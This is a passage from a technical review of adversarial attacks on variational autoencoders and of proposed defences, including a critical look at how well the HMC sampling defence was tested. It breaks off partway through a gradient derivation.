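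### The first experiments

Tabacof and colleagues relied on latent matching after their output attack failed. For VAEs, they found the KL divergence more effective than the straight-line distance between codes, which was sufficient for ordinary autoencoders with no randomness. The VAEs were slightly more resistant than the ordinary autoencoders, and models of MNIST digits were much more resistant than models of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The researchers also considered keeping the change to the input within an imperceptible radius, as others had done with classifiers, but found that this left the reconstructions too different from the target.

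Kos and colleagues had more success. They attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs, which add a second network during training to make the reconstructions more realistic, and ran each attack for 1,000 iterations. On MNIST, the classifier attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and every image got the intended wrong label. Yet many of the attacked images did not decode to the target digit, because the classifier can confidently label codes that are nothing like those of real images, and the decoder then produces no plausible picture. With latent matching, almost every attacked digit decoded to the target, a zero.

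No attack was best on every dataset. On MNIST, output matching did about as well as latent matching. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 images came out as convincing zeros under latent matching, compared with about five under output matching. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, output matching gave the better results. Output matching was slower because it runs the decoder at every step. Generating a thousand adversarial digits took 734 seconds, compared with 236 for latent matching.

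Their untargeted attack on the latent code usually failed because they penalised the size of the change to the image instead of limiting it to a fixed radius. The distance between two codes can grow without limit, so the optimiser could always improve its objective by distorting the image further. Later untargeted attacks used a fixed radius.

### One model, two objectives

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran the largest of the early comparisons. They tested two plain VAEs and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds up its picture over several steps and can use an attention mechanism to work on one part of the image at a time. They attacked each model on three datasets, with small and large latent codes and 20 pairs of images per dataset. To even out the randomness of the codes, they ran 128 attacks for every point on every curve. These are the average areas under the curve, multiplied by 100, from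 *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*:

| Model | Latent matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, with attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that both recurrence and attention make DRAW more resistant. Their figures support this much less strongly once the two attacks are compared. Under latent matching, the 16-step model without attention seems three times as resistant as a plain VAE, but under output matching it has no advantage. With attention, the 16-step model remains more resistant than the plain VAE, though its area drops from 95 under latent matching to 47 under output matching. Under the more effective attack on each model, going from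 one step to sixteen raises the area from 19 to 26 without attention and from 33 to 47 with it.

DRAW computes a new latent code at each step, so latent matching has to match sixteen codes at once, which may be why it did so badly. Most of DRAW's apparent robustness depended on the choice of loss. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several classifier defences two years later. In the VAE experiments, the researchers tried two standard losses on every model and did not design the second attack specifically for DRAW.

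They still judged autoencoders hard to attack. None of their attacks reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

### Larger models and better directions

That judgement did not hold for larger models. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues attacked NVAE, a deep VAE that represents an image with many levels of latent codes and then produced state-of-the-art images. They used a published model trained on CelebA faces and attacked 15 original photographs, with three targets for each. They matched only the codes at the top levels, because the lower levels mostly hold fine detail.

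When the attack matched the top two levels, the attacked photograph was almost identical to the original, with a similarity of 0.97. Its reconstruction had a similarity of 0.65 to the target's reconstruction and only 0.25 to that of the original. It took on the target's hairstyle, smile and the direction the face was turned. Matching eight levels worked less well, as the reconstruction was slightly closer to the original (0.46) than to the target (0.42).

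The latent measure suggested the opposite, because the symmetric KL divergence between the attacked and clean encodings rose from 281 with two levels to 803 with eight. Part of the increase may come from adding up more levels. Still, anyone choosing an attack by this measure alone would have picked the weakest one.

The same study found a similar disagreement for β-VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes. As $\beta$ increased, attacks moved the encodings less, as measured by symmetric KL. But the attacked images still decoded to something closer to the target than to the original, and the changes to the input were no more visible than at lower $\beta$. This could be because raising $\beta$ widens the encoder's distributions by pushing them towards the broad prior, so a given shift produces a smaller symmetric KL.

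For the untargeted attack, Kuzina and colleagues replaced the encoder with a linear approximation. Let $J_\mu$ be the matrix of derivatives of the code's means with respect to the pixels. A small change $\delta$ to the image moves the means by about $J_\mu\delta$, so the attacker looks for the $\delta$ within the radius that maximizes $\|J_\mu\delta\|^2$. The attacker needs to compute $J_\mu$ only once per image.

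Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, gave an explicit solution to this problem and also took into account how the widths of the distribution change. Their attack uses the matrix

$$G = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

where $J_\sigma$ contains the derivatives of the widths. Averaged over the encoder's random noise, a small change $\delta$ moves the code by a squared distance of $\delta^\top G\,\delta$. Among all changes of L2 length $r$, this is largest along the eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$, where it equals $r^2\lambda$. In other words, the best small attack follows the direction that the encoder stretches most. If the eigenvalues for two directions are 9 and 1, a change of length 0.1 moves the code by a squared distance of 0.09 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second.

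Khan and Storkey show examples from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in which changes of length 0.52 and 0.74 leave the inputs looking unaffected but greatly alter the reconstructions. They propose measuring robustness with scores calculated from the eigenvalues, and report that these scores correlate with $\beta$.

This attack is similar to plain gradient ascent as long as the linear approximation holds. The gradient of $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ is $2G\delta$, so each step of gradient ascent stretches $\delta$ most along the same leading eigenvector. The gradient is zero at $\delta = 0$, which is why an untargeted attack on the encoder has to start from a random point. At larger radii, the eigenvector may not be the best direction, and an iterative attack can change direction as it goes.

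An attacker who has the decoder can improve on $G$. Khan and Storkey also describe a version of $G$ that measures distances between codes by how much the decoder's output changes. It gives little weight to directions in which the code can move without changing the picture.

### Defences built into training

An attack on a VAE often works by moving the code into a region that contains the codes of few or no training images. The decoder never learned what to produce there, so its output can be almost anything. Several groups have tried to train VAEs with fewer such regions, or with encoders whose codes move less when the image changes slightly.

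Raising $\beta$ helps to fill the gaps but blurs the output. The reason is clearer if one splits the KL term of the VAE objective, averaged over the training images, into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole training set and $z_j$ is a single coordinate of the code. The first term is how much information the code contains about the image. The second, the total correlation, measures how strongly the coordinates depend on one another. The third compares each coordinate with the prior. A β-VAE penalises all three, so it also discourages codes that keep the details of the image. A β-TCVAE puts the extra weight only on the total correlation.

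Willetts and colleagues proposed the total-correlation penalty as a defence and combined it with several levels of latent codes in the Seatbelt-VAE. Extra levels alone had not made their models more robust. The researchers attacked a four-level Seatbelt-VAE and a single-level β-TCVAE with output matching and two forms of latent matching, one using the KL divergence and the other the 2-Wasserstein distance, which does not divide a shift by the width of the distribution. Under all three attacks, models with the penalty did better than standard VAEs, and the Seatbelt-VAE did better than single-level models. Its reconstructions also deteriorated more slowly as $\beta$ increased. The retitled version of the paper adds a comparison on classifiers that use the latent codes.

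The ranking was the same under all three losses, which is stronger evidence than a test with one. But all three are standard losses, and none targets the top levels of the hierarchy, unlike the 2021 attack on NVAE. That attack doesn't contradict the result, because NVAE has several levels but no total-correlation penalty.

In earlier work on what they called smooth encoders, Cemgil and colleagues adapted adversarial training from classifiers to encoders by replacing the classification loss with a distance between encodings. During training, PGD searches within an L-infinity radius of the original image for the image whose encoding is farthest from the original's in Wasserstein distance. Training then pulls the two encodings together.

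Their next defence needed no adversarial inputs. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, observed that a VAE is often inconsistent with itself. If it decodes a code into a typical picture and then encodes that picture, the result may not match the original code. Their model, the AVAE, learns to be consistent along a chain that alternates between encoder and decoder. One can train it from scratch or apply the method to a finished VAE without the original training data. They report that the resulting encodings are much less sensitive to adversarial changes.

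Khan and Storkey suggested filling the gaps with mixtures of two training images. They train the encoder to place each mixture between the codes of the two images, and the decoder to reproduce it. This improved their eigenvalue scores for robustness without much loss of reconstruction quality. But these scores depend only on derivatives at the original image, so a model whose gradients vanish there would score well even if a somewhat larger change could still break it.

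### The re-test of 2022

Before Kuzina and colleagues tested their own sampling defence in 2022, they compared some of the older ones under a common attack. They used the untargeted encoder attack with symmetric KL and ran 50 steps of PGD, starting from ten random points for each of 50 images. For each defence they trained models with $\beta$ set to 2, 5 and 10, and reported the most robust. The table gives the similarity between the reconstructions of the clean and attacked images at L-infinity radii of 0.1 and 0.2:

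| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.70 / 0.36 | 0.59 / 0.47 | 0.36 / 0.19 |
| β-VAE | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.20 |

The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.04. On MNIST the penalty helped at the larger radius and made no difference at the smaller one. On Fashion-MNIST the models with a penalty did slightly worse than the plain VAE, and on coloured digits only the β-VAE did better. (The main text of the paper gives the β-VAE 0.75 and 0.50 on coloured digits, while the appendix gives the values in the table. The first pair is identical to the MNIST result, so it is probably a copying error.)

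The reconstruction errors listed for these models match those for $\beta = 2$ in every case. If the selection worked as described, the stronger penalties did not improve robustness further. At least for these models and this attack, this seems to conflict with the idea that robustness generally increases with $\beta$.

Kuzina and colleagues concluded that the total-correlation penalty gave no consistent improvement in models with a single level of latent codes. This re-test casts doubt on the penalty as a general remedy, but it used different datasets from the original work and did not include the multi-level Seatbelt-VAE, for which Willetts and colleagues had claimed the greatest benefit.

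They copied the published results on coloured digits for the models by Cemgil and colleagues instead of rerunning the models. Under an attack with radius 0.1, a digit classifier's accuracy fell to 4% on a plain VAE's codes, compared with 88% on the AVAE's and 89% and 92% on those of the two smooth encoders. At radius 0.2, the AVAE kept 55%. The smooth encoder labelled 0.2 kept 87%, while the one labelled 0.1 dropped to 2%. These labels presumably give the radius used in training, in which case the second encoder lost nearly all its robustness once the attack exceeded that radius.

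These are by far the highest accuracies in the comparison, but Kuzina and colleagues doubted some of the figures published with them. The reconstruction errors they copied for Cemgil's models were between 1372 and 1379, while their own plain VAE had an error of 261. On a second measure of image quality, where lower is better, Cemgil's models scored 11.7 or more and the plain VAE scored 2.1. Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the earlier papers. By the time they published, they had contacted Cemgil's group, and the two groups were working on the problem together.

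The six reconstruction errors differ by less than 1%, although the models differ widely in robustness. That would be consistent with the two groups having computed the error differently, in which case the accuracies could still be right. But if the models do reconstruct images that badly, their robustness came with a large loss in reconstruction quality. Rerunning both sets of models with the same code would show which explanation is correct, but the 2022 comparison did not do that.

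### Why adaptive attacks did not follow

The papers give two reasons, one of which is habit. Kuzina and colleagues followed earlier papers in relying on a standard optimiser, and none of those papers began with a search for a particular defence's weak point.

The other is the assumption, made by Kuzina and colleagues in their main tests, that the attacker has the encoder and, where relevant, the classifier, but no knowledge of the defence. They considered this reasonable because their defence uses the decoder, which the attacker might not have. This is plausible for a service that uses only the encoder and keeps the rest of the model private. But it doesn't fit the image-sharing scenario by Kos and colleagues that first motivated the study of these attacks, in which the attacker has a copy of the whole model. The assumption also rules out output matching, the loss that removed most of DRAW's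 apparent robustness.

Other reasons for the delay seem likely, although no paper offers them. Adaptive attacks are developed by trial and error, which is hard without an agreed test for success. Khan and Storkey complained in 2022 that comparisons of defences still relied on looking at distorted pictures. A researcher learns much less from seeing a slightly different distorted picture after improving the loss by 10% than from seeing a classifier's accuracy fall.

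There was also no shared benchmark. Some studies penalised the size of the change to the input while others limited it, and those that set a limit used different norms or radii. Datasets and scores also varied. Researchers therefore had no common set of published results to challenge with a new attack, and no standard attack for testing a new defence.

Finally, few people worked on the problem. The 2022 overview by Kuzina and colleagues cites seven papers for its list of attacks, and judging by their author lists, these came from only four groups. Most of these groups were proposing defences, so they had little reason to spend months breaking someone else's, as some classifier researchers did. VAEs also received little attention in a broad 2019 review by Wiyatno and colleagues, which restricted itself to supervised classification and left unsupervised learning to later authors. Only one of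 the 29 attacks it describes covers VAEs. The same list includes BPDA and expectation over transformation, so readers could already find these techniques and an attack on VAEs in one paper.

### What PGD already covers

The lack of an adaptive attack is a less serious gap for defences that only change a model's weights. Many of the broken classifier defences had added a component, such as a preprocessing step, a detector or a source of randomness, that the original tests did not attack properly. The total-correlation penalty, the smooth encoder and the AVAE only change the weights, so the trained model is still a differentiable encoder and decoder, with no non-differentiable step for BPDA to replace. An attacker who has these weights and runs PGD from the pixels to the output is already attacking the whole defence.

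A defence that acts only during training can still look better than it is if the attack uses the wrong loss, too few steps or too few random starts. For example, a better-optimised attack reduced the accuracy of the diverse ensemble by Pang and colleagues to zero. Adversarially trained classifiers are also ordinary networks once trained, but they mostly withstood the same scrutiny. We therefore can't predict whether a defence will hold up just from knowing that it acts only during training.

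The VAE experiments could be improved on all three points. No loss is consistently the most effective, so a stronger test would attack each image with several losses and keep the most damaging result, which none of these experiments did. In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues varied the radius and the loss but kept the number of PGD steps at 50.

It also matters how scores from different random starts are combined. Kuzina and colleagues found in 2021 that different starting points led to different adversarial inputs, but they averaged the scores over all of them. The 2022 study had 500 adversarial inputs for 50 images, so it probably did the same. Suppose nine of ten runs leave the reconstruction with a similarity of 0.8, and the tenth reduces it to 0.1. The average is 0.73, but a real attacker would use the input from the tenth run. Classifier tests normally count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

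Training can also damage gradients without adding a component to the model. If a layer saturates or nearly cancels its input, the gradient reaching the pixels may be too small to guide PGD unless the attacker repairs it. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) deals with this problem.

A fixed attack was enough to break many of the models tested, so a stronger one would not change the conclusion about them. In the 2022 comparison, an attack with radius 0.1 left classifiers of digits and clothes with at most 11% accuracy, whether they used the codes of a plain VAE, a β-VAE or a β-TCVAE. The Seatbelt-VAE, the smooth encoders, the AVAE and, to a lesser degree, DRAW with attention appeared to withstand fixed attacks, so their robustness is still an open question. The first thing to try on them is a better-optimised PGD attack with several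 losses. PGD on the encoder alone would not fully test the defence that Kuzina and colleagues proposed in 2022, because that defence adds a random sampling step after the encoder.

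## A sampling defence tested by its own authors

In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues proposed a defence that leaves the trained VAE unchanged and corrects the latent code before anything else uses it. They hypothesised that attacks work because the attacked image gets a code that is improbable according to the decoder and the prior. If so, moving the code to a more probable place should undo much of the damage.

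The relevant distribution is the posterior $p(z \mid x)$, the probability of each code given the image. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$, so the decoder and the prior determine it without the encoder. The encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x)$ is a quick approximation to it, and attacks exploit images for which the approximation is poor. Suppose the encoder maps a slightly altered picture of a 4 to a code that decodes to a 9. The decoder assigns the picture a very low probability given that code. Some other code decodes to something much closer to the picture, and its posterior probability is far higher. Schott and colleagues had used the same fact when they searched for codes through the decoder instead of using an encoder.

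### From the encoder's code to a probable one

The defender encodes the attacked image $x^a$, draws a code from the encoder's distribution, and uses it as the starting point for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC is a random sampling procedure that uses gradients to move towards the probable regions of a distribution and explore them. The defender then passes the final code to the decoder, or to a classifier that works on latent codes.

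HMC treats the code as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape, and gives it a momentum $m$. The total energy is

$$H(z, m) = U(z) + K(m), \qquad U(z) = -\ln p(x^a \mid z) - \ln p(z), \qquad K(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, m^\top m$$

The height $U$ is low where the code explains the image well and is also plausible under the prior. (The paper prints $K$ with a minus sign, but its own formula for the joint distribution only works with a plus.) One HMC step goes as follows:

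1. Draw a random momentum from a standard normal distribution.
2. Make $L$ short moves of size $\eta$. Each one changes the momentum by half a step down the slope of $U$, moves the code along the momentum, and changes the momentum by another half step.
3. Accept the new code with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise go back to the old one.

An exact simulation of the ball would keep the total energy constant, so the acceptance test corrects for the error from using finite steps. If the energy rises by 0.5, for example, the procedure accepts the new code with probability $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%.

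For MNIST, Kuzina and colleagues used 500 HMC steps of 20 moves each, or 10,000 moves per image, all of which require gradients from the decoder. For models with several levels of codes, they update all the levels together. The procedure requires no retraining, so one can combine it with any defence that acts during training.

The defender never sees the clean image, so HMC moves towards codes that are probable for the attacked image. This helps only if those codes are also good codes for the original.

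### What the theorem guarantees

Kuzina and colleagues back this up with a theorem about total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Let $q^{(t)}(z \mid x^a)$ be the distribution of codes after $t$ HMC steps on the attacked image $x^a = x + \delta$. Their Theorem 1 compares it with the encoder's distribution for the clean image:

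$$\mathrm{TV}\big(q^{(t)}(z \mid x^a),\, q(z \mid x)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}\big(q^{(t)}(z \mid x^a),\, p(z \mid x^a)\big) + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)} + o\big(\sqrt{\|\delta\|}\big)$$

The first term on the right is the remaining distance between the distribution of the chain's samples and its target distribution. It shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. The second is the encoder's approximation error on the clean image, which does not depend on the attack. The third covers the change in the posterior when the image changes from $x$ to $x^a$, and the notation means that this term shrinks faster than the square root of the size of the change in the image.

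The proof goes from one distribution to the other in three stages, via the posteriors for the attacked and the clean image. By the triangle inequality, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most the sum of the distances for the three stages. Pinsker's inequality bounds the second and third distances by $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. The last step is to show that the two posteriors are close. If their KL divergence is expanded in powers of $\delta$, the linear part contains the posterior average of the derivative of $\ln p(z \mid x)$ with respect to the image. That average is zero because the probabilities of all codes must still add up to one after the image changes, so the divergence shrinks faster than $\|\delta\|$.

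The theorem holds however the attacker found $\delta$, whether by a fixed attack, an adaptive one or luck. No experiment can establish something that general. But we can learn little from the theorem about the attacks that anyone has run, for two reasons.

One is the third term, which describes the limit as the change approaches zero. It gives no number for a radius of 0.1 or 0.2, and Kuzina and colleagues note that the underlying result holds only for asymptotically small radii.

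The other is the chain. The first term vanishes only in the limit of infinitely many steps. After a finite number of steps it depends on $x^a$, which the attacker chooses, so an adaptive attacker could look for images on which the chain converges slowly.

For at least one model, convergence seems doubtful even without such an attacker. For CelebA, the paper lists 1,000 HMC steps, each a single move of size 0.0001. The random momentum shifts each coordinate by only about $0.0001 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.003$ in total, while a standard prior has a spread of 1. The slope of $U$ would have to stay at around 20,000 to move the code another 0.1. The defence still improved the reconstructions of faces, so a chain can apparently help without converging.

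### A VAE with one pixel

A simple case with an exact solution shows how large the third term gets. Suppose an image has a single pixel $x$ and its code is a single number $z$. The prior is a standard normal distribution, and the decoder outputs $z$ (a weight of 1) plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The posterior is then normal with mean $0.990x$ and standard deviation 0.0995. Assume the chain has converged and the encoder is perfect, so the first two terms are zero.

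If the attacker shifts the pixel by 0.1, the mean of the posterior moves by 0.099 and its width stays the same. The KL divergence between the two posteriors is therefore

$$\frac{0.0990^2}{2 \times 0.0995^2} = 0.495$$

and the bound is $\sqrt{0.495/2} \approx 0.50$. Three sizes of shift give the following values:

| Shift of the pixel | KL between the posteriors | Bound on TV | Exact TV | Change in the mean reconstruction |
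|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.099 |
| 0.2 | 1.98 | 0.995 | 0.68 | 0.198 |

Total variation can't exceed 1, so at a shift of 0.2 the bound rules out almost nothing. The bound gets weaker with more pixels. If 784 pixels all depended on the same code in this way, a shift of 0.01 in each would give a KL divergence of about 3.9 and a bound of 1.4, which rules out nothing. The numbers depend on the assumed noise, but a real decoder with hundreds of pixels would have to be very noisy for the bound to be useful at a radius of 0.1.

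This isn't evidence against the defence, because the last column shows that the reconstruction moves by slightly less than the pixel did. The attack fails even where the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Total variation counts any change in the distribution of codes, including changes that make no visible difference to the picture. At practical radii, support for the defence therefore has to come from experiments.

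### Results against a fixed attack

In the main experiments, Kuzina and colleagues made adversarial inputs using the encoder but ignoring the HMC step, then ran the defence on those inputs. To damage reconstructions, they used the same encoder attack as in their re-test of older defences. They also attacked linear classifiers that predict a label from the latent code. The table shows their results for a plain VAE with and without HMC. Each pair of numbers is for L-infinity radii of 0.1 and 0.2.

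| Task | HMC | Similarity of reconstructions | Accuracy at radius 0 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 0.70 / 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.08 / 0.05 |
| MNIST | Yes | 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 0.59 / 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.14 / 0.13 |
| Coloured MNIST, digit | No | 0.36 / 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
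| Coloured MNIST, digit | Yes | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.16 / 0.11 |
| Coloured MNIST, colour | No | as for digit | 1.00 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| Coloured MNIST, colour | Yes | as for digit | 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.62 |

The reconstructions improved in every case, from a slight gain on clothes to an almost full recovery on coloured digits. HMC also raised the similarity for β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs on all three datasets and at both radii. But on MNIST, the plain VAE with HMC outperformed both of them with HMC, so the training penalties added no benefit. HMC also improved the hierarchical NVAE on both digits and faces.

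The classification results are weaker than they look. A classifier that guesses among ten classes is right 10% of the time, but a successful attack pushes accuracy below that because it steers images away from the right answer. Anything that scrambles the codes would bring accuracy back up to about 10%. With HMC, accuracy under attack is 11% to 16% for clothes and coloured digits, so most of that gain could come from scrambling alone. The 19% and 25% on MNIST are further above chance, and the recovery of the colour label, at over 60% with seven possible colours, is clearly real.

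HMC also makes classification from the codes less accurate when there is no attack. At radius 0, accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on MNIST, from 78% to 56% on Fashion-MNIST and from 100% to 42% on coloured digits. The paper's abstract states that performance on non-attacked inputs does not decrease, which is correct for reconstructions but not for classification. The squared error on clean images fell from 579 to 478 on MNIST, from 814 to 764 on Fashion-MNIST and from 261 to 206 on coloured digits, as one would expect, since HMC looks for codes whose decoded picture fits the input.

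A plausible reason is that Kuzina and colleagues trained the classifiers on the encoder's means, while HMC produces codes that differ from those means. Training the classifiers on codes produced by HMC might recover much of the loss, but the paper reports no such experiment.

They also tested the hypothesis behind the defence. For 500 attacked inputs with a radius of 0.1, they measured how much less probable the attacked input's code was than the clean image's code, given the clean image. HMC reduced this gap, which is consistent with the hypothesis, and a test of whether the values with and without HMC came from the same distribution gave a p-value of 0.029. This supports the hypothesis only modestly, because the 500 inputs came from only 50 images and the test treats them as independent.

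The number of HMC steps mattered less than one might expect from the theorem. On plain and coloured MNIST, similarity and accuracy both rose sharply between 0 and 100 steps, then stayed roughly level. An attacker could therefore approximate the defence fairly well by simulating 100 steps instead of 500. The plateau doesn't establish that the chain converged, since a chain stuck in the wrong region would also stop improving.

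### An attacker who knows about the sampling

In one experiment, Kuzina and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker ignores the defence. The attack looks for the change that moves the code as far as possible *after* HMC has run:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} \; \big\| \tilde z^a - \tilde z \big\|^2, \qquad \tilde z^a \sim q^{(t)}(z \mid x + \delta), \quad \tilde z \sim q^{(t)}(z \mid x)$$

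After each update of $\delta$, the attacker reruns HMC with new random numbers. The experiments use radii up to 1 and compare the similarity between the clean and attacked images with the similarity between their reconstructions.

The two similarities were about equal, so they concluded that the attack had failed. When they removed HMC from the same objective, the attack did much better against the undefended model, and applying HMC then reversed most of the damage. They describe attacking with knowledge of the defence as much harder than attacking without that knowledge.

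In the pictures of attacks at large radii, the attacker who ignores HMC adds noise until the image is meaningless, while the attacker who simulates HMC changes the digit itself, turning one 4 into a 0 and another into a 9. At a radius of 0.1, the adversarial input is almost indistinguishable from the original.

This goes further than most tests of VAE defences. The objective covers the whole path from the pixels to the corrected code, whereas Tramèr and colleagues criticised several classifier tests for leaving the defence out of the attack. A higher objective value also means a larger change in the corrected code, though not necessarily in the picture.

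### Robustness or a failed search

There is good reason to expect some real robustness. If the digits are pure black and white and the prior is ignored, a picture of a 9 fits the attacked image better than the original 4 only when the pixels in which they differ move more than halfway on average, which takes a radius above 0.5. A chain that always found the best-fitting codes would therefore resist any attacker's attempt to swap digits at a radius of 0.1 or 0.2. This argument also predicts the altered digits at large radii, which are hardly adversarial inputs, because the image really does show a different digit.

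But the actual chain doesn't always find those codes. The fixed encoder attack brought the similarity of the defended reconstructions on MNIST down to 0.76 at a radius of 0.2. The attacker who simulated HMC should at least have matched this, since an attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack. Yet in the plot for the adaptive attack, the similarity stays at roughly 0.7 or higher up to a radius of 1. The two experiments measured distance between codes differently, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the adaptive attack did about the same damage with more information and five times the radius, so it probably wasn't optimised well.

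The similarity between the clean and attacked images supports the same conclusion, because it also stays at about 0.7 or higher. At a radius of 1, the attacker may turn any black pixel white and any white pixel black, and so could replace a digit with any other picture. Athalye and colleagues listed it as a sign of misleading gradients when an attack fails even with no limit on the change. Here the attack did succeed in changing some digits, but on average it seems to have altered the images much less than it was allowed to.

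The structure of the defence makes trouble with gradients likely. All three causes that Athalye and colleagues identified are present:

- The acceptance test is a yes-or-no decision, so the output can jump when the image changes slightly.
- Every run draws new momenta, so the gradient is random.
- The full MNIST setting chains together 10,000 moves, and a gradient that passes back through all of them can easily vanish or explode.

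Kuzina and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the second cause, saying that the chain may follow a different path after every update, which makes it harder to learn a useful change. In an appendix, they list randomness as an advantage of HMC over searching for the most probable code, and cite the adaptive experiment as support. But attackers broke randomised classifier defences by averaging, which suggests that randomness should not count as an advantage.

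The problem can be severe in the one-pixel VAE. Suppose the current shift is 0.01 and the chain has converged. The mean codes for the clean and the attacked pixel are 0.0099 apart, but each sampled code is typically about 0.1 away from its mean. If the attacker draws one new code for each, their difference has the right sign, and the step goes in the right direction, only 53% of the time. Averaging the gradients from 100 pairs raises this to 76%. If both chains use the same random numbers, the deviations cancel in this simple model, and the sign is always right.

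The paper reports none of the checks that would separate a robust defence from a failed search:

- **Averaging over chains.** The attacker would apply EOT to several HMC runs at each step.
- **Fixed random numbers.** The attacker would use the same momenta and acceptance draws for both images and keep them for a number of updates. A test with new random numbers afterwards would show whether the attack depends on that particular draw.
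- **A stand-in gradient.** The attacker would use BPDA to get a usable gradient through the chain.
- **More steps and restarts.** A longer run, also started from the results of the fixed attack, would show whether the objective was still rising.

If the stand-in were the identity function, which worked against many classifier defences, the backward pass would skip HMC and return only the encoder's gradient. This would be the ordinary attack, which the defence handles best. The result of a long chain depends less and less on its starting point, so the image affects it mainly through the energy $U$. A better stand-in would keep that path, for example by replacing the chain with a short run of plain gradient descent on $U$, or by differentiating the lowest point of $U$ directly. In the one-pixel model, this lowest point moves by 0.990 for each unit of change in the pixel, exactly like the posterior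 mean.

An attacker could also target the chain's convergence. At small radii, an ideal chain would return to a good code, so the attacker needs a starting code from which the real chain can't return before it stops. The latent-distance objective rewards such starting codes, but an attacker following a noisy gradient may never find them.

Repeating the experiment would take some guesswork. The paper doesn't give the length of the chain inside the attack or explain how gradients pass through it. The instructions for Kuzina and colleagues' public code list scripts for attacks with and without the defence, but no separate script for the attacker who knows about HMC.

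### What a stronger test would have cost

The defence is slow, and an attack that simulates it is slower still, because it has to run the chain at every step. Kuzina and colleagues measured the time per image for different numbers of HMC steps:

| Model and dataset | No HMC | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, MNIST | 0.0001 s | 0.0099 s | 0.0505 s | 0.1011 s |
| VAE, coloured MNIST | 0.0001 s | 0.0110 s | 0.0553 s | 0.1111 s |
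| NVAE, CelebA | 0.429 s | 6.512 s | 31.551 s | 63.031 s |

On CelebA, an attack with 50 PGD steps against 1,000 HMC steps takes 50 × 63 seconds, or about 53 minutes. This covers only the forward runs for one starting point and one chain per step. Their main experiment on faces used ten starting points for each of 20 photographs, which would take about a week. Averaging over ten chains would take ten weeks. The backward pass would add more time, and storing a long chain would require memory.

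On MNIST with 500 HMC steps, the same calculation gives 50 × 0.0505 seconds, or about 2.5 seconds per attack. Attacking each of 50 images from ten starting points would take about 21 minutes, and averaging over ten chains would raise that to three and a half hours. With 100 HMC steps, which already gave most of the benefit, the ten-chain version would take about 40 minutes. Even if the backward pass multiplied these times by five, the whole test would take less than a day.

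The computation required is therefore a fair explanation for the lack of an adaptive test on faces, but it doesn't explain why testing on digits stopped after an adaptive attack failed. Most of the classifier papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined had also stopped at that point. Three years later, in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, another group optimised its attacks with this HMC defence switched on.

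## An outside adaptive attack on defended autoencoders

*ALMA* (Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2025) first described the attack used in that test. Callies joined them for later versions of the paper, in which they renamed the attack GRILL. None of the four had worked on the HMC defence.

GRILL is a general attack on autoencoders that deals with one way a gradient can go wrong. It was not designed with HMC in mind, but the GRILL paper optimised it against models with the HMC defence in place.

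### How a weak attack can look like a robust model

Several groups had noticed that attacks on autoencoders need more visible changes to the image than attacks on classifiers. Tabacof and colleagues had attributed this partly to differences in how the two kinds of output work. Ramanaik and colleagues suspected that flaws in the attacks were also a cause.

An autoencoder $Y$ is a chain of layers $f_1, \dots, f_n$. For an attack that tries to move the reconstruction as far as possible from the clean one, the chain rule gives the gradient

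$$\nabla_{x_a} \big\| Y(x_a) - Y(x) \big\|^2 = 2\, J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_n^\top \big( Y(x_a) - Y(x) \big)$$

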